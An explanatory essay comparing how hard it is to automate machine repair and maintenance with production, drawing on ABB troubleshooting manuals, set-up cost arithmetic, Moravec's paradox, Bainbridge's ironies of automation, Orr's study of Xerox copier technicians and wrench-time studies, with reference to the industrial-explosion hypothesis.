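# Automating maintenance and repair compared with automating production

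## Repair work, production work and why the difference matters for robot growth

Maintenance is all the work that keeps a machine usable: inspection, routine servicing, replacement of parts and repair. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the standard vocabulary of electrical engineering, and its entry *maintenance* (2015) also includes management and supervision, so planning a repair counts as maintenance. Repair is the narrower job of returning a failed or worn machine to working order, which includes finding the fault, fixing it and checking the result. A production task is a step in making a new product, and a worker or machine usually repeats it many times on near-identical parts. Factories have automated much of their repetitive production, but people still do most of the diagnosing and fixing when production machines break.

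There are many machines to repair. In *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the International Federation of Robotics (2026) estimates that a record 5 million industrial robots were in use at the end of 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier and over twice the number seven years before. Factories installed just over 600,000 new ones during 2025, 59 percent of them in China, and the federation expects 655,000 more in 2026. These figures exclude service robots, such as those that clean floors or carry goods around warehouses. The federation reports that suppliers shipped almost 250,000 service robots for professional use in 2025.

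Whether machines can take over repair as they took over production is a practical question for factories. It also bears on how fast a robot workforce could grow if robots built more robots but people still had to repair them.

### One breakdown, from alarm to logbook

Suppose a robot arm in a car-body shop stops mid-shift and its controller shows code 10020, "Execution error state". In a troubleshooting manual, ABB (2010), a large supplier of industrial robots, explains that the program has stopped because of a "spontaneous error". Under probable causes, ABB writes only that many malfunctions may lead to this condition. It advises users to study the event log, fix the fault and, if necessary, reset the program before restarting. The 2018 revision of ABB's *Operating manual* has the same wording. ABB explains another code, 10132, as meaning that the controller could not determine why the program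 stopped.

In this case the alarm signals the fault. But an arm can also keep running while its movements drift, and then somebody has to see that the welds are in the wrong place, or hear a bearing grinding.

The next step is diagnosis, or working out which fault explains the machine's symptoms. The technician reads the other messages in the log. ABB also recommends asking whoever was operating the robot when the problem began, and finding out whether anyone has recently repaired it, moved it or changed its software. Suppose the operator remembers the arm straying from its path and making a noise. ABB lists seven possible causes of an inconsistent path in order of probability, from poor calibration to brakes that do not release properly. To find a bad motor, the technician follows the noise and watches the tool's path to work out which axis is at fault.

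Manuals do not always contain the information a repair needs, as one anecdote from ABB's user forum illustrates. In *Event code 50444 after robot collision*, Juanjo described two collisions that produced an event code listed in neither the controller's troubleshooting guide nor the robot's manual. The arms and connectors looked undamaged, and Juanjo asked other users what the cause might be and how to restart the controller. Another technician happened to have a newer edition of the guide and replied with an extract containing the missing information.

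Getting access can be dangerous. Some parts may be hot. If oil has leaked onto a motor's brake, the arm can collapse under its own weight when the power goes off, and ABB warns that a failed holding brake can cause severe injury or death. Technicians also tend to work under pressure, and the trade magazine EC&M describes them taking shortcuts, such as failing to isolate every source of energy before they start.

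The technician then removes the suspect motor from its gearbox. This can also help with diagnosis, because some signs of damage are visible only once the motor is off. If the problem is a worn bearing inside the motor, ABB instructs technicians to replace the complete motor rather than the bearing. This makes the motor a replaceable unit, a module designed to be swapped whole instead of repaired in place. Computer engineers use a similar term, *field replaceable unit*. In SNIA's storage industry dictionary, it covers both parts that customers can swap themselves and parts that need trained service staff.

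The unit being repaired or replaced determines how specific the diagnosis must be. IEC's *fault diagnosis* (2015) covers identifying and characterising a fault, while IEC's *fault localization* (2015) covers finding the faulty part at the level where maintenance will act. A technician who is going to remove the whole motor needs to know which motor is faulty, but not which bearing.

Refitting can introduce new faults. Cable loops that are too tight strain as the arm moves, and chafed insulation can short a signal to earth. According to ABB, poor work on the internal cabling can produce a stream of erratic messages that match no malfunction, which makes the new fault harder to diagnose than the original. After a motor swap, the controller may also show that the axis has lost its calibration, which someone must restore before the robot can go back to work. The technician can then test the program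 in manual mode, at no more than 250 millimetres per second, before returning the arm to production.

The last step is to write down what happened. ABB points out that a fault history lets troubleshooters see patterns they couldn't see from a single breakdown.

Reliability engineers divide the job in much the same way when they estimate how long repairs will take. *MIL-HDBK-472 Maintainability Prediction*, a guide to a US military handbook, lists preparation, fault isolation, disassembly, interchange, reassembly, alignment and checkout. The list leaves out noticing the fault beforehand and recording it afterwards. Even without those steps, swapping the part ("interchange") is only one of seven.

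### A spot weld on the same line

A robot can join two sheets of steel by resistance spot welding. Its electrodes clamp the sheets together and pass a current through them, and the heat from electrical resistance melts the metal where the sheets touch. The electrodes stay in place briefly, then move to the next spot and repeat the process. *Improved Training Strategies for Physics-Informed Neural Networks using Real Experimental Data* (Zak, 2025) describes one set of experiments in which the current ramped up for 133 milliseconds and the main weld lasted another 266 milliseconds.

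A car body needs between 7,000 and 12,000 resistance spot welds, according to *A Finite-Difference Based Parallel Solver Algorithm for Online-Monitoring of Resistance Spot Welding* (2022). *Analysis of the Microstructure and Mechanical Performance of Resistance Spot-Welding* (2024) gives a lower figure of 4,000 to 6,000 per vehicle. Engineers can work out the position, pressure, current and timing of each weld once and reuse them on every car of the same model. Quality still varies because voltage fluctuates and electrodes slip out of alignment, but the order of the steps stays the same.

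The technician repairing the stopped arm starts from a symptom, and the result of each check determines what to do next. The same fault may not recur for years. EC&M reports that many plants treat each repair as a unique problem for a technician to solve, and have written procedures for maintenance but none for repair. It advises against this and urges plants to write repair procedures too. Some of the apparent disorder of repair may therefore come from how plants organise it rather than from the machines.

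Some maintenance is more predictable than repairing a stopped robot arm. The IEC's *preventive maintenance* (2024) defines the term as work that slows deterioration and makes failure less likely, such as greasing a joint on schedule. The US Department of Energy's *Corrective Maintenance* covers the repair, restoration or replacement of equipment that has already failed or malfunctioned. Preventive jobs can be nearly as regular as production. For example, plants mill worn welding electrode tips back into shape, and *An Unsupervised Condition Monitoring System for Electrode Milling Problems* (2022) presents a way to detect when the milling goes wrong. Automating such scheduled upkeep is weak evidence that a machine could find out why a robot arm has stopped.

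### Autonomous and teleoperated robots

In its robotics vocabulary, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with a degree of autonomy that moves about, handles objects or positions them. Autonomy here means the ability to perform intended tasks based on the machine's current state and sensing, without human intervention. An industrial robot is an automatically controlled, reprogrammable arm with at least three programmable axes. The count of 5 million covers industrial robots, including arms that repeat a programmed path all day, so it does not measure how many robots could handle an unfamiliar fault.

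An autonomous robot senses, decides and acts without a person controlling its movements, whereas a person controls a teleoperated robot from a distance. ISO classes teleoperated manipulators as "robotic devices", which lack some of the characteristics of a full robot. The distinction matters for repair because a teleoperated arm still takes up an operator's time, although it can spare a technician from entering a dangerous place and may let one expert serve several sites.

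### Capability, cost and use

People often conflate three questions when they argue about automating repair: whether a machine can do the task at all, whether it can do it more cheaply than a person, and whether anyone has put such a machine to use. The International Federation of Robotics makes a similar distinction when it refers to applications that are "technologically feasible and economically viable".

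A laboratory might build a robot that does the motor swap described earlier, unbolting the old motor, fitting the new one and recalibrating the axis. That would show that a machine can do the job, at least on that model of arm and with that much room around it. But a plant where such a motor fails once in several years could still lose money on the robot unless the robot had plenty of other work to do. If no plant owned one, an outsider could not tell from that alone whether the robot was incapable, too expensive or merely new.

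Rapid robot growth would also change costs. A repair robot that stands idle most of the week is a poor purchase at today's prices but might be a sensible one if robots became very cheap. The absence of repair robots from today's factories is therefore weaker evidence about a world full of robots than repeated failure in the laboratory would be.

### The industrial explosion and the case against it

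The industrial explosion is the hypothesis that physical output would grow at an accelerating rate if robots and factories built more robots and factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, describes a network of factories that would reproduce itself by making parts, the machines that make the parts, and the machines that make those machines. No individual robot would have to copy itself. Growth would speed up as experience made robots cheaper to build. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought tentatively suggests that a doubling might take about one year with present physical technology and abundant AI to direct the work. In one calculation, Forethought assumes that robots reproduce without any human help, though it accepts elsewhere that human bottlenecks could slow growth.

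The speed of such growth depends on the net replication rate, which is the yearly rate at which machines build new machines minus the rate at which they are lost. If 100 machines build 50 more in a year and 10 wear out for good, the rate is 40 percent. The federation's figures allow a loose comparison with the present. Installations in 2025 equaled about 13 percent of the robots in place at the start of the year, while the stock grew by 9 percent, so roughly 4 percent must have dropped out of the estimate. People still did much of the building, so the 13 percent is not a replication rate in Forethought's sense. Repair directly affects the loss rate, because a broken machine counts as lost if nobody fixes it.

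The sceptical claim is that repair would hold this growth back. Premise by premise, it goes:

1. Machines need repair.
2. Repair needs people.
3. People do not multiply with machines.
4. Therefore the supply of people who can do repairs caps the growth of the machines.

*Maintenance, repair, and overhaul of robotic systems* (Vieira and Herrmann, 2025) gives a typical schedule for robots: daily inspection, an overhaul every three to five years, and refurbishment after 10 to 15 years, when technicians replace defective bearings, brakes, gears or motors. Vieira and Herrmann relied on a small research literature and on company websites, so the schedule is better evidence of what firms recommend than of how often robots fail. Owners can also scrap a broken machine and build another instead of repairing it, which would save the technician's time but raise the loss rate.

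Most of the dispute is about whether repair needs people. Vieira and Herrmann report that repair takes software, electrical, mechanical and control engineering skills, and that skilled staff can be hard to find. Nobody doubts that people do this work now. Judging whether machines could do it instead requires theory, studies of what technicians do all day, and tests of AI on diagnosis and of robots on disassembly. Exposure scores, which estimate how far a technology's abilities overlap with the tasks of a job, give a rougher indication. Repair robots already in service are evidence of actual use, and employment records can show whether maintenance jobs survived where production jobs did not.

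It is almost self-evident that the human population will not grow in step with the number of machines over a few years, but the number of people available for repair can change much faster than the population. Population and training figures are the relevant evidence. Forethought supposes that if AI took over office work, enough people might move into manual jobs to double physical output once. That shift would raise the limit on repair labour but not remove it.

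Whether the number of machines has a limit depends on human repair hours, the hours of human work needed to keep one machine running for a year. Determining whether there is a limit requires both a growth calculation and evidence about repair. If the hours per machine stay fixed, the number of technicians limits the number of machines. Halving those hours doubles the number of machines the same technicians can keep running, so the limit can rise even while machines still need some human repair.

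## Theoretical arguments about whether repair is harder to automate

How far human repair hours can fall depends on how much of the work machines can take over. Several well-known arguments suggest that repair will be among the last kinds of work to be automated. Some concern what machines can do, and others concern whether automating the work is worth the money. The oldest arguments predate robots that learn from examples, so their assumptions may no longer hold.

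### Routine and non-routine work

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, divided work into routine and non-routine tasks. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them as computer code. Their examples of routine manual work include repetitive assembly and moving a windshield into place on an assembly line, while truck driving and cleaning buildings are non-routine. They also count medical diagnosis and testing hypotheses as non-routine mental work. A technician working out why a robot arm has stopped does similar work.

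Both parts of repair, diagnosis and handling, therefore look non-routine. The three economists expected computers to make people better at non-routine mental work, such as diagnosis. They saw limited scope for computers to replace or help people in non-routine manual work, such as handling, and their formal model mostly leaves such work out.

Their evidence supports the general idea that routine work is automated first. Across 140 US industries, those with more routine work in 1960 had adopted computers more widely by 1997. Industries with a routine share 10 percentage points higher tended to rank about 19 places higher, out of 100, in computer use, but the routine share accounted for only a tenth of the variation between industries. The measure of non-routine manual work also fits repair poorly. It is a US government rating of how well a worker must coordinate eyes, hands and feet, and its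 example tasks include driving a bus, tending cattle and performing gymnastics.

A larger problem is that the definition depends on what programmers could do at the time. Autor and colleagues gave driving through city traffic as an example of a non-routine task. Self-driving cars are now on public roads, and their developers did not have to write down every rule of driving because the software learned much of it from data. Technicians may know a great deal that they cannot put into words, but machines may still be able to learn it.

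### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained the difference by arguing that evolution has been refining animals' senses and movements for up to a billion years, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old and seems hard only because people are new to it. The observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

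Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives a more detailed version of the argument. The human genome holds far too little information to specify the connections of an adult brain, so evolution must have acted on how the brain is built and how it learns. The learning of perception and movement had the most time to improve and was under the strongest selection pressure. Erdil therefore expects car mechanics and plumbers to resist automation for longer than software engineers. He also proposes as a rule of thumb that AI will master a task sooner if the best people at it are further ahead of the average person with the same training. If experts outperform average workers by more at finding faults than at turning bolts, the rule implies that AI will learn diagnosis before disassembly. Erdil calls his overall account speculative.

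Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He points out that nobody has tested it by taking a broad sample of tasks and rating how hard each one is for people and for machines. Researchers tend to discuss tasks that are hard for one and easy for the other, and pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Leaving those out would make human and machine difficulty look opposed even if they weren't. Narayanan also notes that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning produced a sudden improvement around 2012. He thinks a similar breakthrough could come in robotics.

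I find the objection about sampling persuasive, but the paradox has a more basic limitation here.

Even if Moravec was right to distinguish thinking from handling, production also involves plenty of handling, so his distinction doesn't explain why factories could get around the difficulty of automating it and repair shops mostly could not. Factories automated spot welding without giving robots a toddler's perception, because an arm that repeats a fixed path on identical car bodies hardly needs to see.

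### Repetition and the cost of setting up

One explanation is cost. Before an automated task saves any money, somebody has to buy the equipment, program it, test it and make it safe. The investment pays off when

$$N \times s > F$$

where *N* is the number of repetitions, *s* is the saving on each and *F* is the fixed cost of setting up.

Suppose a welding robot costs 200,000 dollars to set up and saves 0.50 dollars per weld. It pays for itself after 400,000 welds, or 8,000 cars at 50 welds per car. These figures are illustrative, and the saving per weld is probably too high. But even if the robot saved only 0.05 dollars per weld, it would break even after 80,000 cars, or about five months of production at a plant building 200,000 cars a year.

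Suppose the same 200,000 dollars buys a machine that does one kind of repair. The repair is needed 40 times a year, and the machine saves 100 dollars each time. That is 200 times the saving on a weld, but it adds up to only 4,000 dollars a year, so the machine takes 50 years to pay back. The return is 2 percent a year, and a plant that borrowed at a higher rate would never recover its money.

The same calculation also limits automation in production. *Redeployment or Robocalypse?* (Waldman-Brown, 2020) draws on interviews with 21 owners of small and medium-sized factories in Ohio. Most of the factories made many different products in small numbers and automated piecemeal, whereas firms with long runs of one product could spread the set-up cost over large batches. Cyprus Mail's *The robot apocalypse is hard to find* (2021) describes Gent, a Cleveland parts maker that supplied fasteners for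 Tesla's battery packs but was never assured that the work would last long enough to justify buying robots for it.

Modest reductions in set-up cost would not make the repair machine economical. According to the trade association AMT, ABB claims that its simulation software can cut the cost of creating a production line by up to 40 percent. A 40 percent cut would reduce the payback time in the repair example from 50 years to 30.

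General-purpose robots could change the result much more, because one machine can do many jobs. Suppose a robot costs 100,000 dollars and teaching it each kind of repair costs another 2,000. Teaching it 50 kinds brings the total to 200,000 dollars again. If each kind is needed 40 times a year and each repair saves 100 dollars, the robot saves 200,000 dollars a year and pays for itself in one year. At two hours per repair, it would be busy for 4,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. If one repair in ten failed, costing 500 dollars instead of saving 100, the average saving would drop to 40 dollars and payback would take two and a half years.

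*Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (2026) presents a similar calculation for production, as the smallest batch worth making:

$$\text{minimum batch} = \frac{C_{\text{fixed}} + C_{\text{switch}}(\gamma)}{p - c_{\text{marginal}}}$$

Here *p* is the price of a unit, *c* is the cost of making one more, and γ measures how readily the robot adapts to new tasks. As γ approaches 1, the cost of switching to a new product approaches zero. A repair that never recurs is a batch of one, so automating it is worthwhile only if preparing the robot costs less than the robot would save by doing the repair once.

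Teaching costs may already be falling that far, at least in simulation. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), three AI models each learned 50 manipulation tasks. The model usage fees for learning all 50 and running 1,000 test episodes ranged from 308 dollars with the cheapest model to 1,911 with the most expensive, or roughly 6 to 38 dollars per task. A plant would also have to pay for the robot and check that it could do the job on real equipment. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of research on such robots, lists high system costs and difficulty fitting new components into existing plants among the remaining barriers.

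Fixed costs can leave machines doing much less than they could. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* reports that automating 80 percent of computer vision tasks was technically feasible. After accounting for the cost of customising the software for each business, only 23 percent of worker tasks, measured by pay, were feasible and worth automating. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds such costs into a general theory and shows that AI's advantage over workers depends on the scale of each task.

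The relevant scale for repair can be much larger than one plant. If 50,000 arms of the same model each develop a certain fault once in ten years, the fault might hardly ever occur at a single plant, but the fleet would need 5,000 repairs a year. If automation saved 100 dollars per repair, the savings would cover 200,000 dollars of development costs in under five months, provided each site had a suitable robot to run the software. The repetition argument therefore gets weaker as the number of identical robots grows, as it would in an industrial explosion.

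### Hidden state

Contrary to what all of this assumes, repairs of the same kind often differ, because the repairer does not know the machine's condition at the start. Engineers use *hidden state* to mean facts about a system that affect what happens but that nobody can observe directly.

A robot replacing a windshield would face a less predictable job than one installing windshields on an assembly line, because the old glass has to come out first and the frame around it may have rusted or bent since the car left the factory. Assembly Magazine describes a factory system in which a robot picks up each windshield from a fixed location and carries it to a predetermined insertion point. Sensors then project laser lines across the edges of the glass and the opening to measure them. Tesla's instructions for replacing a windshield, revised in July 2026, list a blade handle, a glass removal kit and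 an adhesive gun for the technician, though Tesla's choice of hand tools does not prove that a robot would fail.

Autor and colleagues cite the economist Herbert Simon for the principle that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. Factories pay for that control by buying parts made to set tolerances, installing fixtures to hold them in place, and employing inspectors to reject the ones that do not fit. A repairer has to work with a broken machine in its existing condition. Corrosion may have seized a bolt, or an earlier technician may have fitted a different cable without recording it.

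In Maintworld's *The Last Technician*, the engineering professor Diego Galar argues that hidden state explains why robots now routinely inspect plants but seldom intervene in them. Technicians cope with a poorly documented machine by changing the order of steps, improvising tools and feeling how much force a part will take. A robot that relies on a digital model of the plant can make mistakes if someone has changed the plant without updating the model. Galar blames equipment design more than robots' lack of dexterity, and wants engineers to redesign equipment for robots. His explanation is plausible, but the article is an opinion piece and has no trial results to show how much hidden state matters.

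Hidden state can be less of an obstacle than the number of possible combinations suggests. If each of ten bolts might be free or seized, there are 1,024 combinations, but a robot that could recognise a seized bolt by its resistance would need only one procedure for removing it, which it could repeat for each seized bolt. Repair is harder to automate when one unexpected problem causes another. For example, a seized bolt might snap, so the robot has to drill out the stump, and the drilling leaves metal chips beside an open gearbox.

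Production also depends on conditions that aren't directly visible. A roboticist at a firm that installs welding robots showed Waldman-Brown's team a badly welded block and listed a dozen possible causes, including the welding wire's diameter and the room's temperature. The firm's robots still needed a person to set them up and troubleshoot them. Its engineers laughed when the team asked when machine learning would let the robots diagnose their own errors, though that was in 2019 or earlier and is a poor guide to current AI. Factories keep unexpected problems rare and have a person deal with those that occur.

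### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote mainly about control rooms in process plants, such as chemical works. Designers there tried to eliminate human operators as unreliable, but still left them every task the designers could not think how to automate. Operators therefore had an arbitrary collection of duties, including diagnosing faults, often with little support.

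Automation also makes the remaining work harder to do well. Operators lose manual skills they rarely use and are slower to recall knowledge they seldom need. Classroom teaching is a weak substitute for practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

Plans for AI-driven factories have a similar division of labour. *ROSA* (2026) describes a near-term "robot factory" in which fleets of general-purpose robots do known production tasks while human operators handle exceptions.

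Bainbridge's argument is another reason not to infer too much from the scarcity of repair robots today. People are left with the tasks that designers have not yet managed to automate, and Bainbridge noted that a product's value does not always justify automating every mode of operation.

The argument also implies that cutting human repair hours per machine by 90 percent might cut the need for expert technicians by much less. Robots would probably take over common repairs first and leave people the rare and difficult ones, so the remaining hours would demand more skill and offer less practice. However, some of the operators Bainbridge described had to take control of a running process within minutes or even seconds, while a robot arm that has stopped safely can usually wait for an expert.

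### Repetitive repairs and varied production

Several cases suggest that repetitive repairs can be automated and that varied production resists automation. We would expect the opposite if repair were hard to automate simply because it is repair.

Changing a tyre needs little diagnosis, wheels come in a limited range of designs, and a busy shop does the job all day. If a robot cost 200,000 dollars to set up and saved 10 dollars on each of 40 tyre changes a day, it would save 120,000 dollars over 300 working days and pay for itself in 20 months. Swapping the battery of an electric car is easier still if the manufacturer designed the car for it, with a standard pack in a known position. A robot could replace a faulty pack with the same movements it uses to exchange an empty battery for a full one, though the ordinary exchange is not really a repair because nothing has failed.

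Some steps in a repair also resemble production. Once somebody has straightened and prepared a damaged car panel, painting it is much like painting a new one. CollisionWeek's *Quebec Fix Auto Locations Install Paint-Spraying Robots* (2026) reports that a shop in Dorval became the first collision repair facility in Canada to install a particular paint-spraying robot. Trained technicians operate the robot, which applies paint in programmed patterns.

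Sewing is a difficult case for the routine/non-routine distinction. Autor and colleagues used finger dexterity as their measure of routine manual work, and the example tasks include sewing trimmings onto articles and packing eggs, fruit and vegetables. Yet people still do much of the world's sewing, because cloth stretches and folds as it moves. Wire harnesses, the bundles of cable that connect a vehicle's electrical parts, cause similar trouble because cables bend. With a one-off metal part, the material may be perfectly predictable, but the set-up cost can't be spread over other parts.

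| Job | Frequent at one site? | Starting condition known? | Fault to find? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot weld on a new car | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Tyre change | Yes | Mostly | Rarely |
| Battery swap on a car designed for it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Painting a prepared panel | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Sewing a garment | Yes | Yes, but cloth shifts during the work | No |
| Making a one-off metal part | No | Mostly | No |
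| Repairing an arm with an unknown fault | Rarely | No | Yes |

Repair is therefore hard to automate largely because the work is varied and the setting is uncontrolled. A factory that makes one-off products has much of the same difficulty, while a workshop that replaces the same module all day avoids most of it.

Some differences remain even when a repair task and a production task are equally varied. Repair often starts with an unexplained symptom, while a production worker usually knows what the finished product should be. Repair also involves undoing joints made to hold, without damaging the parts around them. Variety is also harder to remove from repair work, partly because identical machines wear differently. Engineers also have good reason to redesign a part that keeps failing in the same way, so the faults that persist may tend to be less predictable.

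Mistakes can also do more harm in repair than in production. A factory can discard a spoiled part and start another, but a repairer's mistake may destroy the machine being repaired. This difference would shrink if robots became cheap, because an owner could let a repair robot attempt a difficult job on a broken robot arm and scrap the arm if the attempt failed.

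## What studies of technicians at work show

Researchers can check how varied repair work is by following technicians on their calls. The best-known study of this kind is *Talking About Machines* (1996), in which the anthropologist Julian Orr described the people who serviced Xerox photocopiers. Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, PARC, had hired Orr in 1979 to give technical support for machines under development. By 1984 he was studying the company's field technicians instead.

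### Xerox's copier technicians

Orr used participant observation, which means joining in a group's work while recording it. He had been a technician himself, and before going into the field he spent three weeks on Xerox's training course for the 1075, a copier that made 70 copies a minute and kept a log of its errors. Stewart Brand writes in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* that this training let Orr blend in with the technicians and follow their jargon.

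Orr (2000) reports in *Lessons from Frankenstein on Technology and Society* that Xerox saw its technicians' job as "directed rote repair of identical broken machines". But Orr found that copiers had their own quirks and that new kinds of failure kept appearing. Xerox had designed its 1075 copier for fewer than 40,000 copies a month, but some customers needed six or seven times as many, and unanticipated faults soon followed.

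The service manuals set out decision trees in which each test result led to another test or to a part to replace. The engineers who designed the copiers wrote these procedures with management and without the technicians, so the manuals contained nothing technicians had learned in the field or about faults that emerged after the manuals were printed. They also gave no reasons for the tests. Technicians tried to work out the purpose of each one, partly because they had to explain the fault to the customer. Sometimes a procedure recommended replacing every circuit board in the machine, which no technician would do. Technicians did value the schematic diagrams, because seeing how the parts connected helped them trace a symptom to its cause.

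Brand retells a case from Orr's book about a fault involving the dicorotrons, four components that control the electrical fields used in copying. A short circuit in a dicorotron used to burn out a circuit board. Xerox introduced a better board that survived the short, but the copier crashed and displayed the code E053, which indicated a blown circuit breaker and had many possible causes. The manual's entry for E053 listed components to replace but omitted the dicorotrons. If a technician ran the copier until it failed enough times, a second code, F066, occasionally appeared, and its entry led to the right part. Two technicians searched for the fault for four hours before they saw F066. They then fitted a new dicorotron, and the copier ran normally.

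Almost all the labour in that repair went into diagnosis. The fault arose from an improvement to the machine, so even a perfect manual for the original design would not have covered it.

The senior technician who solved the problem told his colleagues about it in what Orr called a "war story". These stories spread solutions among people who usually worked alone, but technicians also told them in the middle of a diagnosis. In a passage from the book quoted in *Reproducing Knowledge* (Cox, 2007), Orr explains that technicians often knew many facts about a machine but could not form a clear picture from them. Recalling similar cases helped them try out other interpretations. Technicians made most of the hard diagnoses Orr observed by reinterpreting known facts and then running new checks to test the interpretation.

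Some of the facts technicians needed weren't in the machine. Customers' misuse caused about half of the problems. In one case Orr recounts, a copier suddenly began making very pale copies, and the technician could find no cause. With nothing else left to try, he changed the toner, and the copies returned to normal. A user mentioned only afterward that they had refilled the bottle with toner meant for another model, which worked with the opposite electrical polarity. A diagnostic program that read only the copier's sensors could not have detected the refill. Another technician examined the spoiled copies in the wastepaper bin and worked out that the fault was different from the one the customer had reported.

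Orr's study is good evidence that following the manual was not enough to keep Xerox's copiers running, but it cannot establish how much repair work in general is like this. He watched one company's technicians, who worked mostly on one family of machines. They told stories about strange faults because routine ones were dull, so the stories are weak evidence of what proportion of calls were difficult. Office copiers also have many untrained users, while few untrained people adjust welding robots. The technicians may have relied on conversation partly because their manuals were poor.

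### Eureka and the attempt to write it down

In 1993 Xerox's service organisation gave some technicians laptops with an expert system, a program that applies rules obtained from specialists. Orr reports that it solved the problems its designers had programmed it to handle, but these were not the majority of problems in the field. He and the colleagues he knew of saw it solve only one real fault, though he says others may have had more success.

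Eureka, Xerox's database of repair tips, grew out of a similar disappointment. Whalen and Bobrow (2011) explain in *Communal knowledge sharing* that they began by building an expert system to help technicians diagnose faults. Watching technicians at work persuaded them that technicians needed help when no standard solution seemed to apply, rather than with known problems. In those cases, technicians often invented a solution.

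Eureka let them share those inventions. A technician wrote a tip in a fixed format of problem, cause and solution, other experts checked it, and colleagues elsewhere could then look it up. Contributors got credit from their peers but no money. An entry for the dicorotron fault might have listed repeated crashes with code E053 as the problem, a shorted dicorotron as the cause, and a check of all four dicorotrons as the solution. It could have saved the next pair of technicians most of the four hours spent on this fault.

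PARC's researchers first developed the system with Xerox's French division, and it spread through Canada on floppy disks without official approval. Cox writes that managers in the United States repeatedly doubted that technicians knew anything worth recording. One of the company's first reactions to Orr's findings had been to put up posters telling technicians not to waste time on war stories.

Xerox measured Eureka's effect in money saved. Cox, drawing on a case study from the business school INSEAD, accepts that Eureka worked and saved the company a lot. But he also points out that Xerox later sold Eureka as a product, and that a public relations agency had advised the company to use PARC's research to improve its reputation. Even a reliable figure for the savings would not show how far human repair hours fell, because a correct diagnosis also saves on parts.

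Cox's main objection is that Eureka recorded technical fixes but lost much of the rest, because a worldwide database has no place for the history of one copier in one office or for how to handle its users. Orr's own remedy had been to give technicians radios so they could keep talking while they worked apart. Orr later observed a tool that let technicians share what they had learned on the job, and found that it was better at supplying information than at collecting it. To contribute, technicians had to draw a general lesson from a particular repair, write it down and submit it for review. This was hard, which neither the designers nor the technicians who helped them had expected. Duplicate tips also built up, which made the right one harder to find.

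Some of these losses look avoidable. A log attached to each machine could hold the local history that a global database leaves out, if somebody, or the machine itself, kept it up to date. Eureka does show that people can write down a useful part of what experienced technicians know.

### Tacit knowledge and retiring technicians

The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was recognising a familiar face, which people do easily without being able to explain how. Philosophers and economists call this tacit knowledge. In discussions of maintenance, people often use the term more loosely for anything a technician knows that isn't in the manual.

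The difference between unwritten and tacit knowledge matters for automation. The dicorotron fix was missing from the manual because nobody had written it down yet, but the technician who found it could explain it in under a minute, so it was not tacit in Polanyi's sense.

The engineer Jesh Ramesh mixes tacit knowledge with knowledge that nobody had written down in a September 2026 article for *American Affairs*, which appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *让制造业回流，美国还面临着一个“大缺口”* (2026). Ramesh used to manage maintenance for a large pulp and paper company, at a mill in Tennessee and nine other sites. The article centres on Craig, a millwright with 30 years' experience who could recognise a failing bearing from the pitch of its squeal or the vibration in a steel walkway. That skill is probably tacit. Craig also knew which modifications were missing from the drawings, why the mill had stopped using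 a certain lubricant, and why a replacement belt differed from the one on the parts list. He could have dictated these facts in an afternoon, but Ramesh explains that the mill never made recording them a priority because Craig was there to ask.

Ramesh argues that the United States is losing such knowledge as its older technicians retire, at a time when automated factories need more of it. Companies can expand production by investing, but their capacity for maintenance depends on how many technicians live within commuting distance and how long those technicians have spent learning the work. Sceptics of an industrial explosion make a similar argument.

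Ramesh's evidence is weaker than his vivid example suggests. He relies on his own experience, conversations with plant managers, and workforce statistics, which count workers and vacancies but don't measure how well repairs go. A direct test would compare how long similar breakdowns lasted before and after a veteran left. Ramesh develops maintenance technology for a living, and Kriti Sharma, who gave a similar warning in Fortune (2026), heads an industrial AI business. They may well be right, but both have a commercial interest in the problem.

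Old machines also make the claim look more general than it is. Some of the paper machines Ramesh describes have century-old frames and have been modified so much that the original manuals no longer match them. New robots of the same model would start out nearly identical, and their controllers could record every software change, but the robots would still wear differently. Holmes (2026), in *AI manufacturing must start with workers*, describes a hypothetical operator who uses AI to gather old maintenance notes on a recurring fault and then has to check whether they apply to the machine's present condition. Better records would make that check easier without removing the need for it.

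### How technicians spend a shift

Diagnosis and hands-on repair take only part of a technician's paid time. Maintenance managers call the hands-on part "wrench time" and measure it by work sampling, in which an observer records what each technician is doing at many moments during the shift. If technicians are travelling in 15 percent of the observations, the observer infers that travel takes about 15 percent of their time.

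The best-documented estimate comes from a study at one plant, reproduced in the *Maintenance Planning and Scheduling Handbook*. Wrench time was 35 percent of a ten-hour day, with a margin of error of 4 percent, so technicians did about three and a half hours of work at the job site. In the first period of the day, each person spent an average of 16 minutes fetching parts, collecting tools and getting to the job. Since earlier studies at the plant, travel had fallen from 21 to 15 percent of the day, and time spent receiving assignments had fallen from 5 to 2 percent. Yet wrench time had not risen from its previous level of about 37 percent, because breaks and unexplained absences took up more of the day.

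Other figures rest on less evidence. Ricky Smith, an adviser at the consultancy GPAllied, puts wrench time at 20 to 30 percent at best in most organisations, according to Equipment World's *Measuring wrench time in the shop and how to get more out of it*. *Facts About Maintenance Wrench Time*, which he wrote with Mobley, gives 18 to 30 percent for most companies, so the two estimates are not independent. Berger, in *Wrench Time*, says that industry experts cite averages from 30 to 50 percent. MaintainX (2026), a software vendor, gives 35 percent and illustrates it with three and a half hours of a ten-hour shift, the same numbers as the handbook's study of a single plant.

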